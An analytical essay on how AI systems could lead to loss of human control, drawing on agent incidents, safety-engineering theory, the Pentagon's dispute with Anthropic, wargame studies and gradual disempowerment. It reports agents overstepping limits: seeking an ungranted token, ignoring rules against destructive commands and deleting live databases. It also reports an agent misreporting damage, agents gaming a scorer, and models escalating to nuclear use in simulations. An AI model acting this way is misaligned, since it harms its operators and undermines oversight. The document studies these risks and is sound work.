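Railway's account differs from Crane's on some points. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access and that the deletion had taken the backups with it. Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway did offer narrower tokens but didn't make the choice obvious, and that the backups only appeared to be gone. Both agree the command took effect at once. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, but the route the agent used had no such delay until Railway added one that week.

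The agent's wrong guess about the test environment was close to a pure malfunction. It gained nothing from erasing live data, and probably wouldn't have done so if it had known what the volume held. But it also searched for a token it hadn't been given for this job, and ignored standing rules against destructive commands. As in the Replit case, the agent did the damage by mistake, but was able to do so because it had disregarded its limits.

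### A clearer malfunction

A cleaner example is the strange answers that older OpenAI models gave to certain rare strings, which Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins investigated in 2023. A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and during training it learns a list of numbers to represent each token. Some tokens were the usernames of people who posted very often on Reddit.

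The likely explanation is that these names were common in the text OpenAI used to build the vocabulary but almost absent from the text it used to train the models, so the models never learned what to do with them. When asked to repeat one, a model might produce an unrelated word, claim that it couldn't hear, or insult the user.

No goal explains this behaviour, and better values wouldn't have prevented it. It was harmless because the models could only produce text. But every copy of a model had the same gap in its training. Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the gap because testers had no reason to type those names.

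### How a small fault becomes a large one

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems with two properties. One is complex interaction, where faults can combine in ways that nobody planned for and that operators can't see at the time. The other is tight coupling, where each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few chances to intervene.

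Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. He also warned that adding safety devices can make a system more complex. Other researchers replied that organisations such as air traffic control run such systems for years with very few disasters. These organisations train constantly and have staff who can halt operations, safeguards that a company may be tempted to give up when it replaces people with agents.

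PocketOS's systems were tightly coupled in Perrow's sense, because nine seconds is too short for a person to step in. Railway's 48-hour delay would have loosened the coupling. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a similar complaint about Claude Code from September 2026, based on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted.

One mistake can also lead an agent to make others. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly discusses a case in which Google's Gemini coding agent proceeded as if its commands had worked when they had not, and so made further errors.

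A fault can also spread when many organisations use the same model. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals will have a failure each year, and the others can take their patients. If instead all the agents share one flaw, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance that something triggers it everywhere, the average is still ten failures a year. But in most years no hospital will have a failure, and in the rare year when the flaw is triggered, all 1,000 will fail together and there will be nowhere to send the patients.

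### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

At 2.32 pm, on a day when prices were already falling, a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These were bets on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The investor used a program set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours because the investor had also considered price and time.

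The rule contained a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume although few real buyers had appeared, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. If volume doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, a 9 per cent target rises from 4,500 to 9,000.

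Between 2.41 and 2.45 pm the price of the contracts fell by about 5 per cent, and offers to buy shrank to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The fall spread to individual shares as other firms' automatic systems paused and their staff tried to work out what was happening. Traders made more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 per cent away from the shares' values moments earlier, some at a penny or $100,000 a share.

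An automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds at 2.45 pm. That was enough for buyers to return, and by about 3 pm most shares were back near their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because the selling program did exactly what its user had told it to, and the fault lay in a badly chosen rule. The cause of the crash is also disputed. The exchange that handled the contracts denied that the sale had set it off, and US prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, saying his fake orders had contributed to it. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders.

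Recovery was also unusually easy. The contracts traded on one exchange, which could pause them, and trades can be cancelled afterwards with few lasting effects, unlike a blackout or a wrong dose of medicine. AI agents would differ from the trading programs in ways that could help or hurt. An agent might notice that a penny is an absurd price for a share in a large company, but it might also look for a way around a pause that was blocking its task.

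### Random errors and consistent ones

Whether copies of an AI system fail together depends partly on whether their errors are consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures this by running the same model many times on the same task and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The paper defines *error-incoherence* as the share of the error that comes from variance.

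Suppose an office agent should pay a supplier $100. If it pays $110 every time, its bias is 10 and its squared error is 100, with no variance. If it pays $100 half the time and $120 the other half, its bias is still 10, but variance adds another 100 to its average squared error. Variance then makes up half the total, so its error-incoherence is 50 per cent. Someone can find and correct the first agent's consistent fault, whereas the second agent looks perfect whenever it pays $100.

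The paper likens bias to misalignment because a biased model keeps missing in the same direction, as if it were pursuing the wrong goal. Failures dominated by variance would look more like industrial accidents. In tests that included science questions and programming tasks, the longer models spent reasoning or acting, the more of their error came from variance, even after controlling for task difficulty. Model size had a less regular effect, as larger models became more consistent on easy questions but often not on the hardest ones.

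The paper infers that future AI systems may cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour more often than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), replied that larger models were more consistent in most settings tested, and that the results don't justify conclusions about how hard future systems will be to align.

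The second objection is stronger, because error-incoherence measures only the share of error due to variance. If bias² fell from 100 to 10 and variance from 100 to 40, that share would rise from 50 to 80 per cent even though both had fallen. The remaining bias could still be the dangerous part. A system whose outcomes vary may also still have a goal, since it might try a different method each time. OpenAI's agents ran for days in July 2026 and made many careless mistakes, but hundreds of them still worked towards fooling the same scorer.

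The distinction is more useful when a company runs several copies of an agent. Random errors tend to affect different copies at different times, so the company can check for them by comparing the copies' answers before it acts. This check helps with a calculation, but not after an agent has already deleted the database. Random errors are also easy to miss in testing. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 100 tests, but a company that uses the agent 10,000 times a day should expect ten such failures.

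### Mistaken beliefs among the people in charge

A fault does more damage when the people who could stop it misunderstand what is happening. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) study this in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, using the safety engineering method that Carlucci and colleagues also use. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) describes a system as a loop in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), analysts search that loop for commands that the controller might wrongly give or withhold, or give at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time. They then ask what could lead to each.

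One possible cause is a flawed *process model*, meaning the controller has wrong beliefs about how the process works. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Staff check samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations, and can change the agent's instructions or the list of terms it must flag.

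In one scenario, the agent learns that certain patterns reveal plots better than the listed terms do, and starts relying on those patterns instead. Staff then find unflagged conversations that contain listed terms, conclude that the agent is failing, and order it back to the list, so the agency becomes more likely to miss a plot. The agent departs from its instructions but shares the agency's aim, and the samples are accurate. The staff make things worse because they don't know why the agent's behaviour has changed.

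Accurate feedback can also reveal too little. Suppose the agent misses ten plots among a million unflagged conversations, and staff check 1,000 of those conversations at random. They have about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the ten. If they found none, they would learn almost nothing about whether the agent was missing plots, but they might well feel reassured.

Some of the other scenarios involve an agent that deceives its overseers, so the method applies to more than malfunctions. Barrett and colleagues examine only a simple loop with human controllers, leave out interactions between agents, and don't claim to have found every path to failure.

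This analysis fits the two database deletions well. Lemkin believed his test and live data were separate, and Crane's company believed its token could only manage web addresses. Both beliefs were already wrong when the agents made their mistakes. Lemkin also relied on the agent for feedback about the damage, and SaaStr says the agent's false answer nearly prevented the recovery.

Barrett and colleagues cite a warning by Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STAMP, that investigators tend to fix the particular event that set off an accident and neglect the conditions that let controls weaken. Replit's separation of databases was sensible, but it did not prevent the PocketOS incident nine months later, in which an agent reached live data using a token left in a file.

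### Could a malfunction cause more than a Deviation?

Both database deletions were Deviations on Apollo Research's scale. The PocketOS deletion would score only 47 even if it had cost $10 million, which is surely too high for a small company that got its data back. Bounded loss of control requires a score of at least 62.

Ordinary software has already passed that line through a fault alone. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion, which would score 66. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. The software had no goal and no AI agent was involved, but it had deep access to millions of machines that all received the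 same flaw at the same time.

An AI agent with similar access could fail in a similar way, so Bounded loss of control through malfunction is plausible. It would most likely require people to have put one model in charge of many important systems, or of a single system where mistakes spread faster than anyone can react. Recovery would also have to be slow, perhaps because the staff who did the work by hand had left or because the backups depended on the same model.

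Strict loss of control is much less likely to come from a malfunction alone. A faulty system doesn't hide from the people repairing it or copy itself to escape them, so they can keep trying fixes until one works. The exception would be a system whose first mistake could be irreversible on a global scale, such as one with direct control of nuclear weapons.

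## Handing AI critical roles: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A malfunction does the most harm when an AI system controls an operation that can fail badly and fast. Armed forces run many such operations and have an unusually strong reason to hand them over to AI, because they expect their rivals to do the same. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who should set the limits on military use of AI, first in private emails and then in two courts.

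The dispute is relevant to the human-led route to vulnerability, in which people themselves give AI the access. It was about what the Pentagon may do with AI, and doesn't show that the Pentagon had let any model choose whom to kill.

### The two restrictions

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. By January 2026 the agencies' terms allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

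Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The objection to autonomous weapons is about malfunction, while the surveillance objection is mostly about what people could do with a system that worked. Anthropic also warned, however, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

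The Pentagon answered that the government decides how to fight and a supplier shouldn't hold a veto. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of something the armed forces depend on.

That is a strong argument about who should decide, since nobody elected Anthropic. But it doesn't address Amodei's point about reliability, because a use can be lawful even if the system isn't good enough for it. The Pentagon would need its own evidence that a model was ready.

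On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

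Anthropic's restrictions existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or block a forbidden use, so the limits depended on the Pentagon's willingness to follow them. Removing them wouldn't have changed any technical safeguard, but it would have ended a promise that gave people inside the Pentagon a reason to stop and question a use.

### Is the vendor's influence a risk?

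The government's justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". This concern is close to an older meaning of loss of control. Stix and colleagues found that defence documents use the term for cases such as an adversary taking over an autonomous or nuclear weapon.

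Michael also cited two episodes. In December, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to a restriction. Later, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

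The claim about remote interference failed in court. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. An installed model doesn't change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

The argument is stronger when applied to those new models. Anthropic shapes how each one behaves, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one for long without falling behind. Tests before installation may not reveal everything the developer has trained into a model, as Anthropic's experiments with Hacker-Opus showed. A model trained to avoid certain tasks might refuse at a critical moment. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the appeals court on the "deeply sobering prospect"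 of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

For the operator, an unexpected refusal is also a failure of control. In a mild case in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Which failure is worse depends on the job. An officer can draft a list of targets if Claude refuses to, but people may die if an air-defence system refuses to fire at an incoming missile.

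But every vendor shapes its models in training. The government conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model, leaving only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic. The argument about vendor influence therefore supports testing models thoroughly and using several suppliers. It gives little reason to exclude one company, particularly one that said openly which uses it would not support.

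### Two laws, two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
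| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Reason the court found for the designation | Retaliation for criticising the government | Refusal of a contract term |
| Designation in November 2026 | Set aside | In force |

In the first case, Judge Rita Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here." Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier, but held that it had punished Anthropic for its views. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

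The appeals court in Washington applied a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deception. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

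Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. This matters for vulnerability because a developer often knows more than its customer about how a model fails, and it has a strong reason to keep quiet if saying "this model isn't ready" could get it declared a security threat. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued for a milder remedy, in which the government simply doesn't buy a model that fails to meet its needs.

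On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

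### What replaced Claude

In early March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 10 September, after the deadline, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it.

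Using several models makes it less likely that one shared flaw will disable everything at once. But when the Pentagon withdrew Anthropic's access, it kept using AI for the work. Anthropic's refusal changed which models do that work, but probably did little to limit what the Pentagon lets models do.

The Pentagon can still authorise much more than its systems are able to do. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, did not let staff build agents or connect the AI to their inboxes. The official could do in 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home what took four hours on government systems. These limits provide some protection, but they also give staff a daily reason to ask for more access.

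### Why rivals grant access that neither wants

The pressure is greater between states. A simple game shows how two governments can both hand AI broad military authority even though each would prefer that neither did. Its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose each of two states either grants AI broad authority or refrains. If only one grants it, that state gains 2 and its rival loses 2. If both do, these effects cancel out. Each grant also adds an expected accident loss of 1 to both states, since an accidental war hurts both. The table lists state A's result first.

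| | B refrains | B grants |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −3, 1 |
| **A grants** | 1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B refrains, A gets 1 by granting and 0 by refraining. If B grants, A gets −2 by granting and −3 by refraining. Whatever B does, A does better by granting, and the same is true of B. So both grant and get −2, although both could have had 0 by refraining. Each judges the danger correctly but ignores the accident loss that its own decision imposes on the other.

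The outcome depends on how the accident loss compares with the advantage of 2. If each grant cost both sides 2.5, each would refrain without any agreement. If it cost them 1.9, both would still grant and would each end at −3.8. The trap is therefore worst when the accident loss is just below 2, almost high enough to deter both sides. Governments that underestimate the danger can do even worse. If both believe the accident loss is 1 when it is really 3, both will grant and each end at −6.

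Repeated dealings can make restraint worthwhile. Suppose the states play every year, and each refrains until the other grants and then grants forever. Breaking the arrangement brings 1 this year and −2 in every later year, compared with 0 for keeping it. If a state values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, it keeps the arrangement when

1 − 2*d*/(1 − *d*) ≤ 0, which means *d* ≥ 1/3

Most governments probably care about next year at least a third as much as this year. But the one-third threshold assumes the rival notices cheating straight away. If the rival takes an extra year to notice, the cheater collects a payoff of 1 twice, and *d* must be at least 0.58. The arrangement also fails if either side thinks moving first would win it a permanent lead, because the loser could never retaliate.

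Verification helps by shortening the delay. If each side could see the other grant authority to an AI before the grant brought any advantage, and could match it at once, each would be choosing between 0 and −2, and both would refrain. But authority is much harder to inspect than missiles. The same model on the same computers may switch from advising an officer to acting alone within hours, after someone changes a setting. Anthropic couldn't see how its own customer used Claude, so a rival state would see even less.

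### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed on very little that would change their competition over AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement is valuable, but it covers only that decision and has no means of verification.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the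 talks.

Even if Bessent's account is accurate, being "involved" is a weak requirement. An officer who approves a list of 50 targets in a minute is involved, but has about one second for each. If the US intends to keep people in every such decision, the Pentagon would have given up little in practice by accepting Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons, but it objected to letting a company write the rule.

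After an earlier summit in September, the US had announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. These may be more useful than the promise because they give the two governments regular contact and a way to explain an accident before the other side responds.

### Whether smaller wars add to the pressure

Most research on AI and war concerns conflict between great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) propose that smaller conflicts, such as civil wars and proxy wars, could also make loss of control more likely. Such conflicts are common. One dataset recorded 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946.

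"Pathways to AI Loss of Control: Capabilities, Access and Triggers" describes several ways war could make losing control of AI more likely. A government short of time and soldiers may deploy an AI system before testing it properly. If a long war wears down the civil service, officials may use AI to replace missing staff in intelligence, coordination and decision-making, which would give a misaligned system more information and authority. And when many different AI systems and people interact on a battlefield, it is harder to notice that a system has gone wrong or to work out which one.

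The game suggests another reason. A government that may not survive the year would place little value on the later benefits of restraint, so its *d* could easily fall below one third.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and decline to put numbers on it, because doing so would imply false precision. It also depends on such governments and armed groups getting access to AI systems capable enough to be dangerous. The effect could also be the opposite, since commanders want weapons that behave predictably, and AI that helps officials without replacing them may strengthen human oversight. The hypothesis is plausible enough to investigate, but there is no direct evidence for it yet.

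### How a failure could spread

Suppose two rival navies each let an AI system coordinate their ships, aircraft and air defences. One system mistakes a fishing fleet for a landing force and raises its alert level, and the other detects the change and responds. If each response is 80 per cent as large as the move that prompted it, the responses gradually die down, but if each is 120 per cent as large, the tenth response is about six times as large as the original move.

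Speed matters as much as size. Over ten exchanges, the two governments have ten days to discover the fishing boats if each exchange takes a day, but only ten minutes if each takes a minute. Kempkey and colleagues argue that Cold War proxy conflicts never grew into a great-power war partly because leaders had hours to decide and could talk to each other. A military that gives AI authority to react faster loses some of that time.

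Neither system in this example is misaligned, and each may be doing exactly what its navy asked. The fault comes from how they interact, so neither navy could find it by testing only its own system. Limits that hold regardless of what the AI concludes, such as a cap on how far it can raise the alert without a human order, would break the loop. But they would also make the navy slower than a rival without them, which is the problem in the game.

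Critical infrastructure could fail differently. Suppose a government expects cyberattacks and lets one AI system defend its hospitals, ports and power companies, with permission to cut off any account that looks hostile. During a real attack, the system misclassifies a routine update as an intrusion and isolates thousands of machines. Administrators all log in at once from unusual places to reverse this. Intruders behave the same way, so the system locks the administrators out too.

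The permission to block accounts turns an ordinary false alarm into loss of control, because the people who could correct the mistake have to go through the system that made it. A separate means of access that the AI can't block would let them recover. But it would also give attackers another target, and a government at war might decide to do without it.

### Language models in wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes crisis simulations in which eight copies of the same language model each ran a fictional country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The least restrained model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety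 training.

Those models are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in about 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model gave in to its opponent, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline, but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

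The deadline's effect is probably the most useful finding, because it shows that a model's restraint in one setting can disappear in another. A military that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have overestimated its restraint.

The 95 per cent figure is much weaker evidence about real crises. It comes from 21 games in a single simulation, whose rules offered nuclear weapons as a possible move. Claude models broke into real companies partly because they mistook the situation for an exercise, and a model that takes a crisis for a game may be just as careless about using nuclear weapons. A fair judgement would also require people to play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a different wargame and found broad agreement overall but significant differences in particular actions.

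These experiments also gave the models complete command, which no government is known to have done. A model that leans towards escalation is less dangerous as an adviser than as a commander, provided the officer it advises has the time and confidence to disagree.

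## Loss of control without a trigger: gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI system ever malfunctions, schemes, escapes or seeks power. In their account, AI would slowly replace people in almost every role that gives them influence, from work and decision-making to art and companionship. For this to happen, AI would only have to keep improving a little at a time.

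*Gradual Disempowerment* challenges Apollo Research's model, in which loss of control is implausible without a malfunction. Apollo's researchers included the paper among the 130 works they reviewed but did not answer its challenge. They left human disempowerment out of their taxonomy because it was too uncertain for their method.

### How people lose their leverage

Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can pressure them by refusing to work, pay or fight, as well as by voting. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* suggests that industrialisation spread this leverage unusually widely. Industrialisation brought workers together in cities, where they could organise and strike, and states came to rely on the taxes and wartime sacrifices of vast numbers of citizens.

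Culture depends on people in a similar way. A group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or staying alive would lose out to other groups, which has limited the most destructive ideas. That limit would weaken if AI did the work instead of people.

If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most jobs, institutions will need people much less. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) summarises work by the economists Korinek and Lockwood, who observe that wages can fall steeply when machines become near-perfect substitutes for human thinking. The paper also cites research showing that tax codes favour capital over labour. This encourages companies to automate jobs to save on payroll, even when society gains nothing in productivity.

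### A state that no longer depends on wages

A hypothetical country has a national income of $1,000 billion, made up of $600 billion in wages and $400 billion in company profits. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. It collects $180 billion from workers and $80 billion from companies, so workers supply 69 per cent of its revenue.

Twenty years later, AI does most of the work. National income has doubled to $2,000 billion, but wages have fallen to $200 billion. The government now collects $60 billion from wages and $360 billion from profits. Its revenue has risen from $260 billion to $420 billion, and workers supply only 14 per cent of it.

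This government could afford to look after its citizens better than before, but it has less financial reason to. Suppose it can spend $10 billion a year either on a health programme that raises wages by 10 per cent or on power stations for data centres that raise profits by 5 per cent.

| Use of the $10 billion | Extra tax revenue before | Extra tax revenue after |
|---|---|---|
| Health programme | $18 billion | $6 billion |
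| Power stations | $4 billion | $18 billion |

The health programme used to bring in more than it cost and now loses $4 billion a year. A finance ministry that has always recommended whatever brings in the most revenue will now recommend the power stations instead, even if its officials care about citizens as much as ever.

Voters could overrule the ministry, but changes elsewhere make that harder. A general strike, which would once have stopped most of the economy, would now barely slow it. If five AI companies earn half of all profits, they pay $180 billion in tax, three times as much as all the workers together. When one of them threatens to move abroad, the government risks losing $36 billion. Voters may also learn about the dispute through assistants and news feeds that the same companies run. If these are designed to hold people's attention, they might rarely mention tax policy, which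 could weaken opposition even if everything they report is true.

Even if voters agreed on a higher tax, somebody would have to write the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law means. Fewer people would then be able to check the advice.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral begins with culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. A distorted culture leads to worse politics, which leads to worse regulation and faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. The spiral in the example began with wages, but if the effects reinforce each other, it could start with either wages or culture.

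*Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, compares such a country to states that live on oil revenue and need their citizens' work less. But Norway, which had strong institutions before it found its large oil reserves, is still a democracy with generous public services. This suggests that the source of a state's revenue changes its incentives but doesn't determine how it behaves. *Position* recommends taxing AI now, while governments still have a reason to look after their citizens. The money could pay for public services, although the tax would also make the state more dependent on AI companies.

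### Accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A *decisive* catastrophe is a sudden event, typically caused by a single superintelligent system. An *accumulative* catastrophe builds up from smaller harms that weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

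Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and insecure household devices have given attackers huge networks of machines. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society not already weakened by these earlier problems might have survived the same attack.

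Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread fast, but the world recovered, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

Her account still includes a trigger, but *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how humans could lose control without one. There may never be a collapse in the imaginary country, and its economy may grow the whole time.

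### Where these accounts conflict with the catalyst model

Accumulative risk is fairly close to Apollo's model, since in both a trigger matters only once something has become vulnerable. But Apollo asks whether a particular AI system has enough capability and access to cause loss of control, while Kasirzadeh asks how fragile society is. The trigger in her account also doesn't have to be a malfunction, since criminals could carry out the cyberattack with AI tools that do exactly what they ask.

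*Gradual Disempowerment* conflicts with Apollo's model more directly. Every AI system in the imaginary country might do what its owner wants, in which case none is misaligned or broken in Apollo's sense. There is also no particular moment when people lose control. Apollo says loss of control can be a "creeping problem" whose start is hard to identify, but its model still requires a catalyst. Apollo also measures severity by economic cost, so its scale would not register a loss of control during which national income doubled.

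One way to reconcile them is to count institutional failure as misalignment. A state that stops serving its citizens is no longer doing what they intended, much like an AI system with the wrong goal. Apollo's claim would then hold but have little content, because almost any social disaster involves an institution that fails the people it should serve. Apollo's remedies also wouldn't address this kind of misalignment, since testing an AI system can't reveal that a finance ministry's incentives have changed.

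Another approach is to treat gradual disempowerment as a way for society to become vulnerable, with a malfunction doing the damage later. Barrett and colleagues make a related point about control systems, which can become inadequate long before anything fails. They recommend regular audits to find such weaknesses, and procedures to stop changes from introducing new ones. This view of disempowerment works if a malfunction follows, but it doesn't cover a country whose people can no longer change its course, because they have already lost control. The *International AI Safety Report* would call this passive loss of control.

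The simplest solution is to limit Apollo's claim to sudden loss of control. This would change little, since Apollo had already excluded disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly treats gradual loss of control as a separate category, which is unintentional and involves many agents. It concludes that much of this risk has to be managed downstream, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

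### Would owners and leaders keep control?

The researcher Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of the theory either rely on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in charge. Wages may disappear, but people will still own the companies. In the imaginary country, owners keep $1,440 billion of profit after tax, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those too.

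Kulveit and some of his co-authors answered him in *Also very rough response*. Kulveit pointed out that property rights exist only while a state enforces them, so people without wages would depend on the state more. Davidson asked why, since owners already depend on the state completely. One of the co-authors replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. That is a good argument about most people, but it doesn't show that the richest owners would lose their power too.

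Davidson also doubts that the few dozen people who lead the United States, China and the main AI companies would let themselves lose power, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has very little say in how much it collects or how it spends the money. Government AI systems might likewise serve the state, with its leaders approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems served a president personally, the country would be closer to a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both citizens and the state to resist this.

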